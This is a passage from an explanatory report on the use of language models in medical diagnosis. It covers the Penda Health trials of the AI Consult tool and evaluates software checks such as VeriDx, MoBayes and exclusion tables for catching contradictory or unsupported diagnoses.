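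It is reasonable to infer that doctors find wrong advice harder to notice when it names a disease similar to the correct one, but none of the experiments with physicians described above compared such advice with wrong advice that named a dissimilar disease. The closest to a direct test is the experiment in which a doctor argued with the models, which were more likely to accept plausible wrong diagnoses than implausible ones. That experiment tested models, not doctors, and a plausible diagnosis is not necessarily a classic look-alike.

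The influence between clinician and model may become more important if confusing similar diseases accounts for a larger share of stronger models' errors in clinics, as it did in the pathology test *CaseScope*. Doctors would then have fewer model errors to catch, but a larger share would be ones they could easily have made themselves.

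## What have trials and error reports from real clinics shown?

Researchers can score an answer to a written case immediately because the diagnosis is already known. In a clinic, they have to follow the patient, and most primary care patients recover whatever the diagnosis was. The largest studies of a language model in this setting come from Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship, treat most patients there.

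### How Penda's tool checks a visit

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reviews what the clinician has written. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an early version in which clinicians pressed a button and chose a prompt, such as one for feedback on the differential. Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it in January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of mild and serious problems. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

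- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can leave the entry unchanged.

If the clinician changes the entry, the model checks it again, but it knows only what the clinician has typed.

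### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In visits from March onwards, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, or one fewer error for every 18 visits.

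The physicians also recorded what was wrong with each diagnosis:

| Fault | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Main diagnosis more specific than the evidence supports | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Additional diagnosis probably wrong | 12.0% | 12.8% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it was one of 25 such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The third row shows that clinicians missed a second diagnosis just as often with the tool as without it. A check that corrects some wrong first diagnoses may therefore do little to prevent satisfaction of search.

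A green response from the tool was also weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final response on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

The study's main weakness is that the physicians judged diagnoses from the notes, without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study), and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only slightly better than chance on whether the diagnosis was an error (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it matters less than the longer notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

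Some of the benefit may also have depended on Penda's management. In the first month, clinicians left so many red alerts unresolved that the two groups looked much the same, and the 6% fall in diagnostic errors could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% in the group with the tool but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the tool ran invisibly.

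The tool did not clearly improve patients' health. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whose medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted.

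### Did patients recover more often?

A randomised trial at the same clinics, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was designed to answer this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

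Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

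Yet the notes were again better with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this result in its headline, though the trial's main outcome was treatment failure.

The two results are compatible. Even if every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error and the tool prevented 16% of those errors, as in the earlier study, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it would probably have missed a fall this small. The trial also offered no incentives to use the tool, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement.

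The trial is therefore good evidence against a large short-term benefit, but it leaves open whether there is a small one. It also tested GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

### How often the advice was dangerous

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and partly followed it in 57%. The panel judged their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. On this evidence, ignored warnings were a bigger problem at Penda than unsafe ones. But a review of red alerts misses cases in which the tool showed green for a wrong diagnosis, as it probably would if the clinician and the model both mistook one disease for a similar one.

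The earlier version had a worse record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was fully removed.

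Penda's own staff had reviewed 100 cases from the early months of that version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the tool's responses were harmful, the chance of finding none among the 99 cases they could assess would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.922⁹⁹). The two sets of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards, unless the tool's advice got worse within a few months.

No serious adverse event in the randomised trial was attributed to the tool, but this does not rule out rare harm. When an event occurs in none of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For 4,693 patients, that limit is roughly 1 in 1,600, or about 250 serious events across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Simulations for the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

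### Faster doctors and unused software

These tools may also save time. The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model product with the European certification needed to sell it for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease using either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Physicians using the software averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. Their first diagnosis was correct 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for physicians using their usual resources.

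Without any help, the two groups had first scored 22.2% and 23.3%, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The software therefore helped about as much as an ordinary search, in less than half the time. But physicians' average confidence after using it was 57%, far above their accuracy. The study used only three cases, all of uncommon diseases, so it provides little evidence about accuracy in other patients. The physicians also did not treat anyone as part of the study.

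*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a working emergency department. The study was an early-stage pilot, not a randomised trial. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that it followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

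Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift also lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 12% chance six hours later (0.72⁶ ≈ 0.14, and 0.14 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.12). Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures would look similar if more patients were waiting later in the shift. Either way, a tool that doctors have to open is least likely to help at the end of a long shift. Penda's automatic checks avoid this problem, although clinicians can still dismiss the alerts.

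### Advice to the public

People without medical training also use language models to decide whether they need a doctor. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. In 52% of the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage).

The cases were constructed for the test, so the 52% does not measure how often real users in an emergency receive bad advice. It also does not measure how often the service confuses diseases, since a model can suspect the right disease and still tell the patient to wait. Unlike at Penda, there was no clinician to examine the patient or overrule the advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or triage at present, and argues that the decisive test will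 be how such tools perform in real triage.

### Why harm is hard to count

Suppose the feverish woman's doctor diagnoses pneumonia, a model agrees, and she dies at home of a pulmonary embolism. Her chart would list pneumonia. Investigators would need an autopsy to discover the error and a software log to discover that a model had supported it. Even then, they would have to judge whether the doctor would have made the same mistake alone, as unassisted doctors often did in the simulated consultations in Madrid.

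Staff reports catch very few diagnostic errors. During the first Penda study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, about one for every 3,300 visits, while the physicians who rated the notes found diagnostic errors in roughly three in ten visits. The two figures measure different things, because the reports were meant for harm and near misses, and most of the errors presumably did no harm. Still, a hospital would learn almost nothing from such reports alone about how often its diagnoses were wrong.

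In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, expanded its reporting network so that healthcare providers can report AI errors and other AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal kinds of failure that no trial looked for, but they cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how often clinicians used the tools without reporting anything. They will also over-represent errors that are easy to notice, because a doctor who has mistaken one disease for a similar one has no reason to report it until the mistake is discovered.

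### Documented cases

The 12 Penda reports include some of the few published accounts of missed diseases in clinics that used a language model. Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but several in which it failed to help:

- A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a clinician without access to the tool failed to recognise the danger. The tool, running invisibly, had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.
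- An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.
- A clinician misdiagnosed a child in a case involving peptic ulcer, and another overlooked a positive test for *H. pylori*, the bacterium that causes many ulcers. The tool suggested no safer alternative in either case.

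In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri describes hearing a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

None of these accounts describes a patient who was harmed because a model mistook one disease for a similar one and the clinician believed it. Such a case would be hard to recognise, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such harm does not happen.

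### Missing data on similar diseases

None of these studies of real patients reports outcomes for a pair of diseases that are easily confused. The Penda trial looked separately at high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and malnutrition, which matter because they are common and often overlooked, rather than because clinicians mistake them for other diseases. Its closest example was malaria, which is easy to confuse with other causes of fever. Clinicians using the tool prescribed malaria drugs after a negative test or without a test to 6 of 30 treated patients, compared with 7 of 29 for clinicians without the tool. These numbers are far too small to show whether the tool helped.

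For many similar diseases, two weeks of follow-up is also too short to detect most of the harm from a misdiagnosis. A man with type 1 diabetes whose doctor diagnoses type 2 may manage on tablets for months before he needs insulin. For rheumatic diseases, *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* notes that a late diagnosis postpones effective treatment and prolongs treatment that does not work.

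A general trial would also have to be very large. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a pulmonary embolism, clinicians miss 20% of embolisms, and a tool halves this to 10%. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 200 patients with embolism in each group, or about 400,000 patients in all, as many as visit Penda in a year. A trial that recruited only patients with fever and breathlessness would need far fewer. For each patient, researchers would have to record the clinician's diagnosis before and after seeing the tool's answer, the result of a confirming test, and what happened to the patient.

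## Can software catch contradictory or unresolved diagnoses?

A trial large enough to show whether a tool prevents one kind of misdiagnosis might need hundreds of thousands of patients. Meanwhile, developers have built programs that check a model's answer before a clinician acts on it. A program can find a contradiction from the list of diagnoses alone, but to judge whether a diagnosis has enough support, it also needs the patient's findings and a description of how the disease normally presents.

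### Tables of forbidden pairs

The simplest check is an exclusion table, a list of pairs of diagnoses that may not appear together. Yu's coding system, Hybrid-Code v2, takes its table from the Excludes1 notes in the American code list. A language model and a dictionary of clinical terms propose codes for a hospital note, and each code must pass five checks. The code must exist, the note must contain evidence for the condition and not negate it, and the condition must be current. Finally, the program blocks any code that forms an Excludes1 pair with another. For an Excludes2 pair it only warns, since a patient can have both conditions.

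The published rule does not specify which of two mutually exclusive codes to remove. As written, it compares each code with every code in the program's knowledge base, which would ban both types of diabetes for every patient once the knowledge base contained both. Yu presumably means to compare each code only with the same patient's other codes. Even then, a program that blocks the second code of a pair keeps whichever one it checked first, regardless of which type of diabetes the patient has.

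Yu tested the system on 5,000 notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. With the exclusion check, the share of assigned codes that were correct rose from 86% to 88%, but the share of notes with at least one correct code fell from 87% to 85%, or by about 100 notes. The check therefore seems to have removed some correct codes too. This could happen because coding guidelines allow some Excludes1 pairs when the conditions are unrelated. Yu also gives "pregnancy codes for male patients" as an example of what the check should block, but this rule would reject the correct record of a pregnant transgender man.

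These figures are weak evidence about impossible pairs, because Yu does not report how many such pairs the program blocked. Without the exclusion check, 3% of the assigned codes did not exist, which is puzzling because the separate check for non-existent codes was still running and should have removed them all.

A hospital could also build a table from medical knowledge instead of coding rules. For CLIMB, the test with artificial patients, Kesmen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 up to 40 pairs of diseases at a time and asked it to sort them into pairs that cannot coexist, pairs that are possible but very unlikely, and plausible pairs. Clinicians then verified the exclusions. The team forbade only the pairs that cannot coexist, so the table still allowed rare combinations.

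The team used its table to build test cases and did not try it as a safeguard in a clinic. The table would also be hard to extend. The 49 diseases in one of CLIMB's sources form 1,176 pairs, and clinicians could review all of them. The roughly 78,000 codes in the American list form about three billion pairs. Clinicians could review only those that a model had marked as impossible, so they would not see the impossible pairs it had missed.

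### Where the check belongs

Software should apply an exclusion table only to concurrent diagnoses, because a differential may rightly contain diagnoses that exclude each other. If a doctor writes "type 1 or type 2 diabetes, antibodies pending" and the software deletes one of the two, it rules out a diagnosis before the test result is back.

To apply the table correctly, a program needs data on whether each diagnosis is confirmed, suspected or ruled out, and when it applied. Medical records often contain this information only in free text, so a language model may have to extract it, and models from 2024 often coded suspected conditions as confirmed. If a model makes that mistake with the diabetes note, the program will correctly flag an impossible pair, but the error will come from the model's misreading of the note, not the doctor's thinking. Asking the doctor which diagnosis is confirmed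 would be more useful than automatically deleting one.

### False alarms

Even an accurate table can produce mostly false alarms if impossible pairs are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sets of diagnoses contain an impossible pair, and that a check catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980. It will raise about 38 alarms, of which about 20 are false. More generally, if a share *p* of sets contain an impossible pair, the check catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

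*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, 48% of flags are correct. If only 5 sets in 1,000 contained an impossible pair, that share would fall to 18%. Wrongly flagging 0.2% of the sets without an impossible pair, instead of 2%, would raise it from 48% to 90%. Developers therefore gain more from removing doubtful entries from the table than from adding pairs to catch the two errors the software misses.

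These numbers are invented because nobody has properly measured how often models assert two diagnoses that can't both be true. But false alarms would cause problems in practice. At Penda Health, clinicians left many red alerts unresolved until managers coached them, even though most of those alerts were sound.

Automatic blocking would be worse than an alarm. In the example, the program would remove a correct diagnosis from about 20 patients. For the 18 real contradictions, it would have to choose which diagnosis to delete. If exactly one diagnosis in each pair is right and the program chooses at random, it will on average correct nine records and leave nine patients with only the wrong diagnosis. The nine wrong records would look consistent, so nobody would have a reason to check them.

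### Coherent but wrong

A consistency check cannot catch a wrong diagnosis that contradicts nothing else in the list. If a model diagnoses the feverish woman with influenza and bacterial pneumonia but misses her embolism, the check will not flag an error. The two diagnoses often occur together, and a table of forbidden pairs cannot detect a missing disease. A diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in a man who has type 1 would also pass, as long as the record does not mention type 1.

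To catch such errors, a program has to compare each diagnosis with the evidence. Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, describe a system from September 2026 that does this for lung diseases. It gives each disease a profile, which lists:

- the core symptoms and signs, and other findings that support the diagnosis
- findings that count against it
- similar diseases that doctors have to distinguish from it
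- information and tests that are still needed
- conditions for closure.

Language models drafted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed them.

When a model proposes a disease, VeriDx matches it to a profile and treats each entry as an obligation. It then labels every obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If a doctor had not yet examined the woman's legs, a simplified profile for pneumonia might give:

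| Obligation | The woman's record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | Both present | Satisfied |
| Account for findings against pneumonia | Clear chest X-ray, which the model ignores | Violated |
| Distinguish it from embolism | No CT scan, legs not examined | Unresolved |

A finding that nobody has looked for counts as unresolved, not absent. Otherwise, a program would treat an unexamined leg as normal and count that as evidence against embolism.

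VeriDx can then make limited changes to the model's answer. It can add a similar disease that the model left out, add a test or delay settling on a final diagnosis. It may remove a diagnosis only if the record contains explicit evidence against it. Here it could add embolism to the differential and a CT scan to the test plan.

Removing a diagnosis is the riskiest of these changes, because the system tells the model at later stages not to put it back. If one in ten patients with pneumonia has a clear X-ray, as in the earlier illustration, a program that treated a clear X-ray as ruling out pneumonia would delete the correct diagnosis for those patients and make it hard to restore.

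### How well VeriDx worked

Cao and Chen tested the system on 188 complex lung disease cases from real patients, with 1,455 medical images. Each case has three stages: the first presentation, the early test results and the later evidence that confirms the diagnosis. At each of the first two stages, the model gives a differential diagnosis and orders tests, then receives only the results relevant to those tests. If it leaves a disease out of its differential, it may therefore not receive the result that would have revealed that disease. After the third stage, it gives a final diagnosis and a treatment plan.

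The table shows GPT-5.5's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "Revision" measures how well the model updated its differential when new evidence arrived.

| Version | Revision | Choice of tests | Final diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| VeriDx without profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| VeriDx without the check on the differential | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
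| VeriDx without the closure check | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Full VeriDx | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Full VeriDx, profiles written by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Most of the benefit came from the profiles. Adding them raised the revision score from 0.36 to 0.68 and the final diagnosis score from 0.62 to 0.71. Without profiles, the checking procedure barely improved the diagnosis and made the treatment plans worse than GPT-5.5's own. So asking a model to check its work does little unless it has something specific to check against. Profiles that specialists wrote from scratch were only slightly better than those a language model drafted, which suggests hospitals would not have to write them all by hand.

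Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by similar amounts. Gemini's score for the final diagnosis rose from 0.59 to 0.71, and Claude's rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

VeriDx helped most when it corrected both the differential and the test plan. For GPT-5.5, correcting only the differential raised the final diagnosis score by 0.04, correcting only the test plan raised it by 0.03, and correcting both raised it by 0.11. This makes sense because listing embolism in the differential helps little if nobody orders the scan, and a model that hasn't listed it may miss what the scan shows.

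The result is less encouraging for similar diseases. Removing the check on the differential, which is meant to make the model rule out alternatives, lowered the final diagnosis score only from 0.71 to 0.69, while removing the closure check lowered it to 0.65. VeriDx may therefore help mainly by keeping the investigation open longer. However, the profiles also name similar diseases, so the experiment does not completely isolate their effect.

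### Doubts about the VeriDx scores

Language models extract the claims from the answer, compare them with the profiles and grade the final result, so an early mistake can carry through to the score. Some of the gains also follow almost automatically from the grading, because VeriDx adds important tests and missing diseases to the answers, and answers score higher when they include important tests and diseases. The team that built the cases worked independently of VeriDx, which helps, but the score for the final diagnosis is still more convincing than the larger gains in revision and choice of tests.

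Another comparison in the same paper raises a doubt about the grading. Without VeriDx, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.56 for accuracy on the staged cases and GPT-5.5 scored 0.30, yet they found similar shares of the correct diagnoses (0.62 and 0.64). GPT-5.5 presumably lost points for adding wrong diagnoses, and part of VeriDx's benefit might come from trimming its lists.

That comparison also supports Cao and Chen's main argument, that many final errors begin earlier in the case. When they replaced GPT-5.5's first differential and test plan with specialists' versions, its accuracy rose only from 0.30 to 0.36. Replacing the second differential and plan as well raised it to 0.88. A jump of this size is expected, though, because a specialist's updated differential nearly reveals the answer.

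VeriDx has so far been applied only to lung disease. Another specialty would need its own guidelines, cases and reviewers. If the system finds no suitable profile for a disease, it can generate one during use, and that profile affects the diagnosis before any physician has reviewed it.

### Leaving the probabilities to another program

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to phrase questions and interpret the patient's replies, and leaves the diagnosis to a separate program. That program stores how common each disease is and how often it causes each finding, and applies Bayes' rule after every reply. It then picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. If one disease reaches a set probability, the program gives that diagnosis. If none does before the questions run out, it gives no diagnosis and leaves the case openly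 unresolved.

Patients often give vague answers, so the language model labels each reply with one of five levels of confidence, and the program converts the label into a weight *c* between 0 and 1. If *b*(*d*) is the probability of disease *d* before the reply and *P*(*v* | *d*) is how often the disease produces the reported finding, the new probability is proportional to

*b*(*d*) × [*c* × *P*(*v* | *d*) + (1 − *c*)].

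Suppose that 40% of patients with embolism and 4% of those with pneumonia have a swollen calf. A clear "yes" has a weight of 1 and multiplies the odds of embolism against pneumonia by 10. "I think so" has a weight of 0.5, which changes the two probabilities to 0.70 and 0.52 and multiplies the odds by only 1.35. The program then moves on to another question, whereas a doctor who heard "I think so" would look at the leg.

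Kesmen and colleagues compared MoBayes, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano handling the language, against larger models that conducted the whole interview alone. Each percentage below is based on 50 simulated patients, with refusals to diagnose counted as errors.

| Test | MoBayes | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, first patient simulator | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| DDXPlus, second patient simulator | 80% | 58% | 60% |
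| AgentClinic (based on medical exam questions) | 76% | 60% | 66% |

MoBayes also kept its accuracy better than GPT-5.4 when the simulated patients were distrustful or confused.

The DDXPlus comparison strongly favours MoBayes, which took its probabilities from about a million training records in the same artificial collection as the test patients, much as the classifier in CLIMB did. MoBayes was also limited to 49 diseases, while the larger models could name any disease. In another test, a language model supplied the probabilities, to remove the advantage of the training records. MoBayes then roughly matched the larger model's accuracy on the cases where it gave a diagnosis, at about a tenth of the price per token. In a test with 100 AgentClinic patients, it was right in 70% of cases, compared with 80% for a version of MEDDxAgent, a system of cooperating language models. The separate program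 therefore makes diagnosis cheaper and easier to inspect, but much of its lead in accuracy probably comes from better data.

Its ability to withhold a diagnosis also helped little at the setting used in the first row of the table, where the system declined to diagnose 2 of the 50 patients and gave a wrong diagnosis to 9. Unlike a language model working alone, the system lets a hospital raise the probability required for a diagnosis, which would mean fewer wrong diagnoses but more unresolved cases.

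### One diagnosis per patient

MoBayes cannot diagnose both types of diabetes in the same patient, because its probabilities must add up to one and it names only the leading disease. For the same reason, it cannot diagnose the feverish woman with both influenza and embolism. If it gives each a probability of 0.5 and requires 0.8 for a diagnosis, it will report the case as undecided, although both diseases are present. The Leeds program for abdominal pain had the same weakness in 1971. Kesmen and colleagues note that more complex probability models could replace the one MoBayes currently uses, including some that allow for diseases that occur together.

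The program also treats findings as independent once the disease is known, so it can count related findings twice, and it misses cases in which two symptoms are informative only in combination. It cannot diagnose a disease that is missing from its list. If a patient has such a disease, the program divides the probability among the listed diseases, and the most similar one may then pass the threshold. A high probability therefore does not rule out this error.

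MoBayes also cannot use information that a patient volunteers in reply to a question about something else. It reads the opening complaint in full, but after that it looks only for the answer to the question it asked. If the woman first mentions her knee replacement when asked about her cough, the program will ignore it.

### Flagging doubt and contradiction

*CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that checks whether its own diagnoses are consistent. It uses a small language model trained to assign short symptom descriptions to one of 24 diseases. The model classifies each description many times with random parts of its network switched off. If the results vary too much, the system sends the case to an expert, which happened in about 18% of cases.

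Hasan and colleagues report 98% accuracy, with 240 of their 1,200 descriptions held out from training. On those 240, that would mean about 5 errors, with about 43 cases flagged for an expert. The flag is useful only if it catches most of the errors, and it will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

In one of the paper's examples, a patient reported only trouble breathing and pressure in the chest. The system diagnosed pneumonia and suggested antibiotics, an oxygen check and possibly a chest X-ray, and the reviewing clinicians approved. But a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism could cause the same symptoms. The system is designed to stop before recommending treatment when it flags a case, so it presumably did not flag this one. CLIN-LLM's written safety rules cover antibiotics and drug interactions, not diagnoses that contradict each other.

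*NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026), which is mainly a design, proposes software that shows clinicians where the evidence conflicts with a diagnosis and lets them correct it. The program records each symptom as present (+1), denied (−1) or unrecorded (0). For each disease, it adds 1 for every expected symptom the patient has, subtracts 1 for every one the patient denies, and divides the total by the number of symptoms in the disease's profile. A negative score warns of a contradiction. The clinician can then add or remove symptoms and run the calculation again.

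Singh demonstrates this on a published case of sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. The language model had put the correct diagnosis first, but the score was −0.024, which signals a contradiction, because the model had listed seven symptoms as denied when the case report supported only one of the denials. After a researcher removed the other six and added an enlarged spleen, the score rose to 0.098 and sarcoidosis came first. The warning exposed a real mistake, but a busy clinician might have dropped the correct diagnosis instead of checking the list of symptoms.

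Singh tested the language model, together with a search tool for rare diseases, on 750 published case reports. In 26 of them, the software recorded a symptom that the patient had denied, such as coughing up blood, as present. In 70% of the 500 randomly chosen cases, neither of the two disease databases behind the scores confirmed the diagnosis. Singh estimates that 97% of those cases had at least one problem that called for a clinician's attention. A program that reported all of these would not help a clinician decide which patients to look at again. No clinician has yet tried the correction step in a study.

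### Which errors each check can catch

| System | Can catch | Will usually miss | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Code v2 | Two confirmed diagnoses that exclude each other; codes for diseases that the note rules out | A wrong diagnosis that contradicts nothing; a disease left out | 5,000 hospital notes, without a count of impossible pairs |
| VeriDx | A missing test, an ignored finding, a similar disease nobody has ruled out | A wrong disease that satisfies its profile | 188 lung cases |
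| MoBayes | A leading diagnosis with too little support | A second disease; a disease not on its list | Simulated patients |
| CLIN-LLM | A diagnosis that changes when the model repeats the task | A mistake the model makes every time | 240 short symptom descriptions |
| NSIDDx | A diagnosis that conflicts with a denied symptom | A wrong disease that fits the recorded symptoms | One case for the correction step |

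For diseases that are easily confused, VeriDx comes closest to what clinicians need, because its profiles list the alternatives and the tests that separate them. It might also catch some impossible pairs, such as a diagnosis of both types of diabetes, if each type's profile requires the model to distinguish it from the other. But the same approach could cause problems when similar diseases occur together, as pneumonia and embolism sometimes do, if the model interprets "distinguish from embolism" as meaning that only one can be present.

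A hospital could combine several checks, such as profiles while the diagnosis is open and an exclusion table once a doctor confirms it, but each check would add false alarms. If five checks each wrongly flag 2% of sound answers, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of sound answers will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.98⁵).

The checks may also fail together, because most of them depend on a language model to turn notes or speech into a list of findings. If that model records the swollen calf as normal, the finding will count as evidence against embolism even when the profile is accurate and the calculation is correct.

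## What checks fall to clinicians, hospitals and regulators?

Software checks depend on what is in the record, so a clinician still has to examine the feverish woman's leg. The hospital has to decide how far its doctors should rely on the model, and regulators have to decide which tools the hospital may buy.

### Five steps for a hospital doctor

Barish and colleagues, three hospital doctors in San Francisco, call their advice the 5R's. For the woman with the new knee, who may have pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, the steps would go roughly like this:

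1. Right task. Models are useful for widening or ranking a differential. Doctors should not use them in emergencies such as a cardiac arrest, or for drug doses, drug interactions or the hospital's own protocols. The woman is ill but stable enough for her doctor to type a summary. If her blood pressure collapsed, the doctor should put the model aside.
2. Right model. The doctor picks a reasoning model for the differential. A tool that searches the medical literature is better for a factual question, such as how reliable a clot test is after surgery.
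3. Right input. The doctor writes a short summary with the findings for and against the working diagnosis, and removes anything that identifies the patient. The prompt asks for a ranked differential with arguments for and against each disease, including diseases too dangerous to miss. To write this summary properly, the doctor has to examine her calves.
4. Review and reconcile. The doctor checks the model's claims against a trusted reference and compares its list with their own. If both put pneumonia first, the doctor asks the model to argue against it. The clear X-ray should then come up, and the doctor can order a CT scan.
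5. Reflect. The doctor spends 60 seconds comparing the two lists. If only the model thought of embolism, was the cause a gap in knowledge or premature closure?

The framework is an opinion piece, and Barish and colleagues report no trial of it. Some steps have more support than others:

| Step | Evidence | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | Models do well on differentials in written cases | The list of tasks to avoid |
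| Right model | Test results favour reasoning models | Matching each kind of model to a task |
| Right input | Research on doctors links reflection to better diagnosis | The format of the prompt |
| Review and reconcile | Experiments show that doctors follow wrong advice | Asking the model to argue against itself |
| Reflect | The same research on reflection | The 60-second pause |

The research on reflection dates from 2008 and 2010, so it did not involve language models. One of the two studies cited in favour of reasoning models is about physics olympiad problems. This may be a citation numbering error, since the reference list also includes a medical benchmark.

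If a doctor asks a model to argue against a leading diagnosis of pneumonia, it can produce arguments whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The doctor should therefore treat the reply as a list of findings to check, not as evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

### Making one's own list first

Barish and colleagues want doctors to think through a case themselves before consulting the model, mainly so that they don't lose the skill. Doing so should also make it less likely that both miss the same diagnosis. Suppose the doctor and the model each miss 20% of embolisms. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If either copies the other's list, both miss close to 20%. The real figure will fall somewhere in between, because both work from the same findings.

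The evidence is mixed on whether doctors should see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. In the skin-condition experiment described earlier, doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

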